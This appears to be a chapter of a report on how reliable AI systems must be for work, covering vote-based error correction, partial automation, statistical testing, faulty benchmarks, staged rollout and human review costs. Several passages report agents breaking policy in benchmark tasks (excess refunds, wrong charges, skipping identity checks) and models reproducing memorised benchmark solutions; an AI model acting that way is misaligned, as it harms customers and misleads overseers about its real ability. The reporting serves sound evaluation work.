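The researchers used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and gave each move to a separate agent, a fresh call to the model with no memory of the earlier moves. Each agent received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The agent then wrote down its move and the resulting position, which went to the next agent. The researchers split the work because a model working alone has to read its own growing record of earlier moves, and its answers get less reliable as the record gets longer.

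For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

When an answer must lead by k votes to win and errors are rare, the chance that a wrong answer wins is roughly the model's error rate raised to the power k. This model erred about once in 1,000 moves when its answers were short, which is three nines of reliability. With a required lead of two votes, it would have six nines and would probably still make at least one mistake in a million moves. With a lead of three, which the researchers used, it would have nine nines and would finish a million moves without error about 99.9 percent of the time.

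In theory, even a model that gets one move in ten wrong could do the job. It would need a lead of eight votes, and about ten answers per move, to have a 95 percent chance of a perfect run. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time would need a lead of three votes for this task and five for one a million times longer.

The run needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million in all. To limit the cost, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. They calculated that a more advanced reasoning model would have cost more even if it got every move right with a single answer. The low cost also depended on asking for one move at a time, because voting works only if answers match, and two long lists of moves rarely match when each contains its own errors. By their formula, asking a 99.9% reliable model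 for 10,000 moves at a time would make the task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

Voting fails when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake. In a test on 10,000 random moves, the researchers ran the model twice, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two answers were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Many of these cases involved very long or badly formatted answers. Once an answer passed about 700 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), the error rate rose to around 10 percent. The system therefore threw out long or misformatted answers and asked again.

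Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. In both wrong answers that the researchers printed, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. It recorded the resulting position differently each time, so the two answers counted separately and split the vote. If they had matched, the vote would have been closer. The right answer kept pulling ahead when the researchers collected more votes afterwards, but a single move that the model usually misreads would be enough to ruin a million-step task.

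The puzzle suited this method for several reasons. The researchers knew the right move at every point, so they could measure the model's error rate in advance and work out how many votes they needed. Each agent needed only a few lines of information, and the moves were all about equally hard. Each move also had one right answer, so the system could compare answers by checking whether they were identical. Two good versions of a paragraph in a legal brief would usually be worded differently, so a person or another model would have to judge whether they meant the same thing, and could be wrong.

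The agents did no planning, either. Cognizant's announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the achievement as carrying out a known plan and leaves planning for later work, though it also looks forward to using such agents in hospitals, factories and government. In a small follow-up experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let agents decide how to break up a multiplication problem. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers tested and about 95 percent of the six-digit pairs. This goes beyond following a given plan, but arithmetic, like the original task, has answers that can be matched exactly.

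Errors in the puzzle are also easy to detect. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), a later paper on the same puzzle, defines an error as moving a disk that isn't on top, putting a larger disk on a smaller one, or putting a disk back where it was. A few lines of code could check every move for these errors. This check would have caught the illegal move in the 18-round vote immediately, but it would not catch a legal move in the wrong direction.

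A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle without any errors. The researchers acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether language models can stay accurate over a long task. That is a fair aim, but the practical lesson is limited, because ordinary software will often be the better choice when someone can specify every step exactly. The method would be most valuable for steps that need a language model but have one right answer, such as copying a date from a scanned letter. The experiment shows that such steps can be made much more reliable at little extra cost. It provides much less evidence about steps that call for judgement, where the model may be consistently wrong.

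### Weak links and partial automation

Kremer's O-ring model helps explain what happens when firms automate some steps of a job and leave people to do the others, as most will. He named it after the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the model, each worker has a quality q between 0 and 1, the average share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. A q of 0.95 can mean that the worker ruins the product 5 percent of the time or always lowers its value by 5 percent. The product's expected value is its full value multiplied by every worker's q. If q halves for two tasks, the expected value falls by 75 percent, however well everyone else works.

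An unreliable AI therefore does the most damage where everyone else is careful. Suppose a product worth $10,000 takes ten tasks, and people do each of them with a q of 0.99. If a firm gives one task to an AI with a q of 0.9, it loses about $820 per product, so the AI has to save more than that to be worth using. If the people doing the other nine tasks have a q of only 0.9, the loss is about $350, because much of what they make is already spoiled. The model predicts that careless firms will adopt mediocre AI first, and that the most careful firms, which include many that do high-stakes work, will wait until AI is more reliable.

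The model assumes that a firm can't replace one good worker with several mediocre ones. That is plausible for chefs, but the million-step experiment made a very similar substitution by combining several cheap answers into one reliable one. For tasks where voting or automatic checks work, AI can avoid the O-ring problem in a way that human workers usually can't.

Kremer also considers work done in stages, where someone can spot a mistake and throw out the faulty item before anyone spends more time on it. In Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was good enough. A mistake late in the process wastes more, so the most reliable worker should come last. Suppose one worker succeeds 99 percent of the time and another 90 percent, and an item is worth $20 at the early stage and $100 at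 the later one. Putting the better worker on the later stage is then worth $7.20 more than the reverse for every two items, one at each stage. This suggests that a firm should first use AI in the early stages, where mistakes waste less and a later worker can still reject the result.

People may also do their remaining tasks better once AI has taken over some of their work. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add this effect to Kremer's model by giving each worker a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest. They call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses.

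The focus mechanism makes the first tasks easier to automate and the last ones harder. Suppose a job has ten equally long tasks, and a person gets each one wrong 2 percent of the time but halves her error rate on a task when she spends twice as long on it. If an AI takes one task, she can spread her time over the other nine, and her error rate on each falls to 1.8 percent. The AI can then err up to 3.8 percent of the time without making an error in the job as a whole more likely. When only one task is left, she spends all day on it and errs 0.2 percent of the time. To take over that task without making the job less reliable, an AI must match her 0.2 percent, about one-nineteenth of the error rate allowed on the first task.

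Extra time probably helps less than this in practice, and a firm that cuts staff until everyone is as rushed as before gets no benefit. But the example shows how a job can be partly automated with few nines of reliability, while fully automating it still requires many more.

Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that firms may automate in jumps even if AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating others. A firm may therefore gain from automating several tasks at once even if none is worth automating alone. They argue that the usual estimates of how many jobs AI will displace are too high where the quality of one task affects the value of the others, because those estimates add up the tasks that AI could do and don't account for how the tasks depend on one another.

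The cost of passing work back and forth between people and AI could produce similar jumps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several neighbouring steps in a row, called a chain. If having a person do the middle step of a chain would save $1 in errors, but handing the work over and back would cost $2, the firm should leave that step to the AI. In their data, AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the one next to it, and it does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered.

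Long chains of AI steps need fewer handoffs, but errors can build up unchecked. At 99 percent reliability per step, an AI that runs ten steps in a row hands over faulty work about one time in ten. At 99.9 percent, it could run about 100 steps with the same failure rate. A firm could then join many short chains and remove most of the handoffs between them, so a modest gain in reliability may greatly increase how much work the AI does.

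## Testing whether a system is reliable enough

A system that never fails in testing may still fail too often in use, because a short test can miss rare errors. Jobs that require lower error rates therefore need longer tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails a share p of its tasks, and one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. Its chance of getting n tasks right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has just watched it do so can rule out any error rate that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. If she sets the cut-off at 5 percent, the highest error rate she can't rule out satisfies

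(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the error rate is below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence.

| Reliability to show | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30 |
| 99% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 |

Demonstrating each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes ten times as many test runs. A perfect score on a 100-task benchmark is only enough evidence to claim about 97 percent reliability. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, calculates that a robot with no failures in 20 trials could still have an error rate of 13.9 percent.

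The rule is common in medicine, where early trials are small. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, warn researchers not to assume a treatment is harmless just because nobody in a small trial was harmed. They also use the rule to plan trials. Up to 31 percent of patients on one cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take a protective treatment with the drug and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can be 90 percent confident that the true rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31 percent.

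The confidence level describes the test, and a bad system will sometimes pass. A system that is exactly 99 percent reliable has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 test tasks without a failure. If a firm tries 20 such versions and keeps whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 percent. The firm should test the version it keeps again on new tasks.

Even a system that errs on only 0.05 percent of tasks, half of what three nines (99.9 percent reliability) allows, has just a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. A firm can allow a few failures if it runs a longer test. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing automated controllers, needs 45 runs to show an error rate below 5 percent at 90 percent confidence if none fail, 77 if one fails, and 105 if two fail. To show three nines at 95 percent confidence, a firm needs about 4,750 runs if one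 fails and 6,300 if two fail.

For many jobs, such a test is affordable. In the earlier example, where an error cost $50,000, the AI could fail on at most 0.109 percent of tasks. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 2,750 tasks without a failure. If a clerk checks each one for $5, the test costs under $14,000, much less than a single error.

For the worst errors, the amount of testing required is impractical. A firm that can tolerate a ruinous error once in 100 million tasks would need 300 million test runs without one, which would take 300 years at a million tasks a year. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives about three billion runs for a limit of one failure in a billion, and researchers at RAND found the same problem when they calculated how many miles a self-driving car would have to cover. In such cases the firm can't rely on test results alone and has to make the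 error impossible or reversible by other means.

The rule also gives an upper limit on the error rate per attempt, and a deployed system makes many attempts. After 3,000 tasks without an error, the error rate could still be 0.1 percent, and at that rate a firm that runs a million tasks a year would have 1,000 errors. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a similar point about tests for dangerous abilities, where developers hope the agent will fail every time. An agent that fails every test run may still succeed in the real world if it can keep trying and save its progress.

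### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Running 100 tasks 30 times each gives 3,000 runs, but the repeats won't reveal a kind of task that the system consistently gets wrong if none of the 100 is of that kind. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share an operator or a set-up.

A test also depends on someone noticing the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when they report that a drug had none. If the people who check an AI's work notice only half of its errors, then 3,000 tasks with no detected error support an upper limit of 0.2 percent on its error rate, not 0.1 percent.

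A third assumption is that the test cases resemble the real ones. Suppose 0.5 percent of a firm's invoices are in a format that the AI always misreads. A test on 300 randomly chosen invoices has a 22 percent chance of including none of them. A test on 300 invoices that an employee picked as typical will probably include none. Random selection from the actual workload is the best protection, though it can't account for new kinds of cases that start arriving next year.

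For some systems, nobody knows what the workload will be. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that engineers normally define reliability for a known mix of demands. An agent that browses the web may meet any page, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed mix to sample for testing. The firm can make the problem manageable by restricting the agent to a narrower job.

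The standard for success may also differ between the test and the job. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject half of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks. A solution can pass the tests and still be hard to read or maintain.

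Changes to the system can also make a test record out of date, and Pan and colleagues count the documents the AI consults as part of the system. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The collection of documents has changed since the test, but the model and the technician have not, and no single component has broken down.

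Frequent model releases limit how many nines a firm can show, because it has to start testing again each time it switches models. Rabanser and colleagues list OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A firm that gathers 3,000 test cases a month needs ten months to show four nines, by which time it may want to switch. If it switches whenever a better model appears, it may never show more than three or four nines for the system it is running. Keeping an older model gives the firm time to finish testing, but it then gives up the newer models' improvements.

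### Wrong answer keys

τ-bench is a benchmark that simulates customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up and changes bookings in a database, and it passes if the database ends up in the expected state. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks.

Princeton's *Benchmark* dashboard describes the faults in the tasks. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Some tasks were ambiguous, and some asked for bookings on dates that had passed. The top score is 58.8 percent in Princeton's table for all 50 tasks and 83.1 percent in its table for the 26 sound tasks, though the two tables may not cover the same models. Kirgis and colleagues found that task faults had also led researchers to understate, by nearly 50 percent, how often leading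 agents succeed in five out of five attempts.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar fault in a successor, τ²-Bench. A customer asked an agent to cancel two reservations and tell her the total cost of her other upcoming flights. Those cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It failed the task because the answer key listed $1,628, which included the flights she had asked to cancel.

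Careful checking in advance doesn't remove such faults. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 programming problems and kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests rejected correct solutions that differed from the original programmer's in some detail, such as the name of a function that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

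These faults affect about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a flawless programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which suggests that much of the remaining shortfall came from the benchmark. The benchmark also overstated ability, because every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them its reasoning included details from the software's release notes.

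OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the new benchmark's 731 tasks were broken too. Human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks was tests so thin that incomplete solutions could pass. For a buyer, a wrong pass is worse than a wrong fail, because the error goes undetected and is counted as a success.

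Errors in the answer key matter more as the required reliability rises. If 1 percent of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect system will seem to fail 1 percent of the time, and nobody can use the test to tell 99 percent reliability from 99.99 percent. Even the double data entry described earlier left 0.14 percent of items wrong. A key made that way would contain about four wrong answers in 3,000, enough to make a 99.9 percent reliable system fail the test.

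To fix this, someone can re-examine every task on which the system and the answer key disagree. For a reliable system, this means a handful of tasks. This check won't reveal cases where both make the same mistake, which is most likely when an AI model helped write the key.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton argue that a success rate leaves out much of what a firm needs to know. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench, and the other was GAIA, which has 165 questions that people find fairly easy but that take several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation. Each model attempted every task five times, and the researchers scored it on four dimensions of reliability.

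- **Consistency** is whether the agent does the same thing each time. If a share p of the five attempts succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². That is 1 when all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 when one attempt differs from the rest, and 0.04 when two do. The researchers also compared the agents' actions and costs from run to run.
- **Robustness** is how well accuracy holds up when conditions change. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and made a fifth of the calls to outside tools fail.
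- **Predictability** is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers measured *calibration*, which is whether tasks rated 80 succeed 80 percent of the time, and *discrimination*, which is whether the successes have higher ratings than the failures.
- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do. A language model judged this from the transcripts.

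The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average can hide a rare disaster.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but several did much worse when the researchers only reworded the request.

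Calibration improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So a model's average confidence may match its success rate of about 70 percent without indicating which 30 percent of cases it gets wrong. This limits how well a firm can use the model's confidence to decide which cases people should handle.

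Newer models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier Princeton-led study, gives examples from the same benchmark. One agent refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget.

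The finding that reliability has barely improved depends partly on what goes into the score. In Princeton's table for the airline tasks, robustness is between 0.85 and 0.99 for all 13 agents, including one that gets only 32 percent of the tasks right, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Another part of the score rewards taking the same steps in the same order, which matters to an auditor but not to a customer who wants the right refund. The weak results for rewording and discrimination are better evidence of a real problem than the flat average.

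The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used two benchmarks and gave each model one set of tools and instructions per benchmark. A different set-up might have changed the results. The model that judged safety can make mistakes. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, so agents with the usual settings may be less consistent than the study suggests.

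The benchmarks are also too small to show that any model has two nines (99 percent) of reliability. Even an agent that got all 26 airline tasks right could have an error rate of about 11 percent, and repeating the tasks five times adds little evidence about other tasks. The study is still useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measures because a capable model is sure to be reliable only if it is perfectly accurate, and current models are far from that on realistic tasks. They are replying to the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, since a model that is always right is consistent and can be fully confident every time. Of two models with the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same tasks, so engineers can find and fix the failures or give those tasks to people, while the other may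 fail on different tasks each time.

The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply suggests. By the researchers' formula, a model with 83 percent accuracy can have an average consistency as low as 0.44, but one with 99 percent accuracy can't score below 0.96. Consistency therefore becomes redundant well before accuracy is perfect, but discrimination and safety do not. At 99 percent accuracy, it still matters a great deal whether the system can identify the one case in 100 it gets wrong, and whether that error misnames a file or deletes it.

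### Releasing a system in stages

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that firms set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to full use, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service. A firm can do this in four stages, giving the agent work where mistakes could do more harm at each stage as evidence of its reliability grows.

If an error costs $1,000 in the earlier example of the clerk, the AI can err on no more than 0.55 percent of tasks. The table gives rules the firm could set in advance. At every stage, the firm should also stop after a single error of a kind it has listed as intolerable, such as paying a stranger.

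| Stage | Cases | Continue if | Stop and investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | 550 past cases | 3 errors or fewer | 4 errors or more |
| Silent running | 5,000 live cases | 18 errors or fewer | 19 errors or more |
| Limited release | 5 percent of live cases | No stop after 5,000 cases | 2 errors in the first 199 cases, 3 in the first 316 or 4 in the first 441 |
| Monitoring | 1,000 random cases a month | 7 errors or fewer | 8 errors in a month, or any change to the system |

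In the *offline test*, the AI does past cases that nobody used to build it. By the rule of three, 550 cases without an error would show an error rate below 0.55 percent. But a good system with a true rate of 0.3 percent would have only about a 19 percent chance of making no errors. This stage is therefore better used to weed out bad systems cheaply. If the test allows up to three errors, the good system passes about 91 percent of the time, and a system that errs on 2 percent of cases passes about once in 200 tries. If the system fails, the firm should fix it and test it on new cases, because the old ones are no longer a fair test.

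Someone should also read the transcripts of tasks that went well. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that accepts a booking reference instead of checking the caller's identity, then changes the booking correctly. Anyone who guessed a reference could exploit the same lapse.

In *silent running*, the AI handles live cases alongside the staff, but only the staff's work takes effect. The staff shouldn't see the AI's answers, and when the two differ, a reviewer decides which is right without knowing which came from the AI. If the AI errs on 0.3 percent of 5,000 cases and the staff on 0.1 percent, the reviewer has about 20 disagreements to settle. If the AI makes 18 errors or fewer, the firm can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 0.55 percent. A system with a true error rate of 0.3 percent passes this test about four times in five.

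The firm has to fix the number of cases in advance. A manager who checks the count every day and approves the system on the first day it looks good enough gives it many chances to pass by luck. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses wider confidence bounds that stay valid no matter how often someone checks, but they require a longer test.

Silent running works best when the job ends in a decision or a document. It works less well for an agent that talks with customers, because the customer responds to what the human clerk said, not what the AI would have said. The firm may have to test such an agent on simulated customers, or have a clerk approve each of its replies, before moving to the next stage.

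In the *limited release*, the AI's work takes effect for a small share of cases, preferably ones where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. Clinical trials offer a model for the stop rules. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, has investigators consider stopping once it is at least 90 percent likely that more than 4 percent of patients will suffer serious harm, which means two serious events among the first 27 patients or three among the first 44. The stop rules for the limited release in the table use the same method with a limit of 0.55 percent. They are deliberately easy to trigger. Even the good system has about a one in eight chance of triggering a stop by making two errors in its first 199 cases, so a stop should lead to an investigation rather than end the project.

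Some bad outcomes happen whoever does the work, so the firm needs a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller after its approval. If none of 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the researchers could have been 95 percent confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they also followed patients who had taken other painkillers. A firm can create a comparison group by choosing at random which cases go to the AI, then compare complaints, refunds or disputes between the two groups.

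*Monitoring* continues for as long as the system runs. Complaints, like the pharmacy staff's reports described earlier, miss the errors that nobody notices. Drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The firm should have people check a random sample of cases. If they check 1,000 cases a month and eight errors trigger an alarm, a system that errs on 0.3 percent of cases causes a false alarm about once in seven years. If its error rate rises to 1 percent, the chance of an alarm in the first month is 78 percent. A rise to 0.55 percent, the most the job allows, would take about five months on average to trigger an alarm, so the firm needs a larger sample if it must detect small increases quickly.

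When the model, a prompt or a tool changes, the system goes back to an earlier stage. The firm can save some work by running the old and new versions on the same cases and checking only those where their answers differ, though this misses cases where both give the same wrong answer. It should also ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed, or at least to announce changes, since otherwise the system may change without the firm knowing it needs a new test.

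## Deciding whether human review is worth its cost

The main objection to the nines argument is that a firm can use a less reliable AI if a person checks its work before it takes effect. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time could then do high-stakes work today, because a reviewer would catch most of its errors. Whether this makes sense depends mainly on what a check costs and what share of the errors it catches.

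### What a reviewed task costs

The break-even rule compared a person, who costs H + pL per task, with an unattended AI, which costs A + qL. Under full review, the firm pays for the AI's attempt (A) and for a person to check it (C). Let d be the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches. With probability qd, a person then has to redo the task at a cost of H. With probability q(1 − d), an error gets through and causes a loss of L. The average cost of a reviewed task is

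A + C + qdH + q(1 − d)L

Suppose the AI's attempt costs $1, a human check costs $15, a person would charge $50 to do the task, and an undetected error costs $1,000. The AI makes an error in 10 percent of its attempts, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those errors.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| AI's attempt | | $1 |
| Check | | $15 |
| Redoing caught errors | 0.10 × 0.80 × $50 | $4 |
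| Loss from missed errors | 0.10 × 0.20 × $1,000 | $20 |
| Total | | $40 |

A person who errs 1 percent of the time costs $60, $50 for the work and $10 for errors. The same AI without a reviewer would cost $101. So the AI is worth using for this job only with review, which brings the cost a third below the person's. Allowing for the errors people make when they redo tasks adds only 80 cents, and a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5 percent of good answers adds $2.25.

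Other changes reverse the result. If a check costs $40, the reviewed task costs $65 and the person is cheaper; the two cost the same when a check costs $35. If an error costs $5,000, the reviewed AI costs $120 and the person $100; the two cost the same when an error costs $3,000. The reviewed AI still gets 2 percent of tasks wrong, twice the person's rate, so it becomes the worse choice once the stakes are high enough, however much labour it saves. For the reviewed AI to compete at any stakes, the reviewer would have to catch 90 percent of its errors.

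Like the automatic checks described earlier, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors adds one nine of reliability. A reviewer who catches 80 percent adds only 0.7 nines. To raise this AI to 99.9 percent reliability, a reviewer would have to catch 99 percent of its errors.

The value of review also changes as the AI improves. The next table varies the AI's error rate and keeps the other numbers from the example.

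| AI's error rate | Unattended AI | Reviewed AI | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $201 | $64 | $60 |
| 10% | $101 | $40 | $60 |
| 5% | $51 | $28 | $60 |
| 2% | $21 | $20.80 | $60 |
| 1% | $11 | $18.40 | $60 |

Review is the cheapest option when the AI errs on between about 2 and 18 percent of tasks. Above that range, having a person do the work is cheaper, and below it, review costs more than it saves. When the AI errs 10 percent of the time, the firm spends about $188 on checking for each error it catches. At 1 percent it spends $1,875, which is more than the $1,000 the error would have cost. But if an error costs $1 million, review is worth $15 a task even when the AI errs only once in 10,000 tasks, as long as the reviewer still catches 80 percent of the errors.

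### Cheap checks and checks that mean redoing the work

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A programmer can run hundreds of tests on a piece of code in a few minutes. An accountant can use software to match every ledger entry to a line on the bank statement. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so that a computer checks each step, and a person only has to confirm that the theorem is the one she wanted. If a check costs $1 instead of $15, the reviewed task in the example costs $26.

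Such checks catch only some kinds of error. Reconciling a ledger reveals a payment for the wrong amount, but not a payment to the wrong supplier if both records name that supplier. Software tests find only the faults their author thought to test for, which is partly why maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass a well-known coding benchmark. A firm that relies on an automatic check should therefore estimate d separately for each kind of error, since d may be close to 100 percent for some and zero for others.

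Other work takes almost as long to check as to do. A lawyer can quickly look up the cases a memo cites, but not the ones it missed. A reviewer also can't quickly find a symptom missing from a medical history or a hazard missing from a safety report. Omissions are generally harder to check than statements because the reviewer has nothing on the page to look at.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory on this difference. In its model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn the true outcome, divided by her experience. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for a computer, reports an error within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. An experienced reviewer can judge sooner but also charges more, so checking becomes more expensive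 if her wage rises faster than her speed.

Catalini and colleagues sort tasks by whether an AI can do them cheaply and whether a person can afford to verify the results. They worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the runaway risk zone. Firms have an incentive to deploy AI on these tasks without review, and other people bear part of the harm. They also suggest that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because users can judge the output in seconds.

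The paper does not test this theory against data. The theory's treatment of delay also makes AI look worse than it should. A human investor's decisions take just as long to prove right or wrong, but firms still employ her because she has a record and can explain her reasons. Slow feedback is a reason to distrust an AI more than a person only if the AI has no comparable record or its errors are harder to predict.

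When checking an AI's answer means redoing the work, the AI may still be useful as a second opinion. Suppose the person in the example does the task herself for $50 without seeing the AI's answer, and someone settles each disagreement for another $50. She is wrong on 1 percent of tasks and the AI on 10 percent, so they disagree on about 11 percent, and the firm spends about $56 per task. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.1 percent of tasks. With a loss of $5,000 per error, the total is about $61 per task, compared with $100 for the person alone and $120 for the AI with the $15 check.

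It is generous to assume that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. In the clinical research data described earlier, having two people type everything only halved the error rate. If the AI's second opinion also only halved the person's errors, the total would be about $81, still below $100. But the firm would use slightly more labour than before it had the AI, so the AI would have made the work more accurate without automating any of it.

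### Evidence from software development

Programming is the best-studied example of people reviewing AI work. Developers usually propose a change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the main version. They also review the AI's suggestions as they write code.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in large, mature software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, but it increased that time by 19 percent.

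Becker and colleagues thought unreliable output was one of five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the example above, review stopped being worthwhile once the AI erred more than 18 percent of the time, so a slowdown at this rejection rate isn't surprising. On the tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That is about 11 percent of the time the tasks would have taken without AI, or a little over half of the slowdown. The researchers warn against relying on any single explanation, and other developers on newer or less familiar projects may well have gained from the same tools.

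After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. A manager who asks staff whether reviewing AI output is quicker than doing the work may therefore get a confident but wrong answer, so she has to time them doing both.

The tools have since improved, and the trial has become harder to repeat. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers now took 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less, but the margins of error for both groups included a small slowdown. METR calls the results "only very weak evidence" of how much AI helps, because developers were reluctant to give it up. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in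 two hours but would take him 20 by hand. The true saving is therefore probably larger than the estimates.

These trials measure time per task, but a firm also needs enough reviewers for everything the AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests.

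| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month and approved the rest without comment. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same author.

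The cost formula treats d, the share of errors caught, as fixed, but d probably fell at this company. Suppose a reviewer who leaves a comment catches 80 percent of errors, and one who approves silently catches none. Reviewers would then have caught 31 percent of all errors before the change and 17 percent after it. The real decline may be smaller, because some reviewers who approve silently have read carefully and found nothing wrong.

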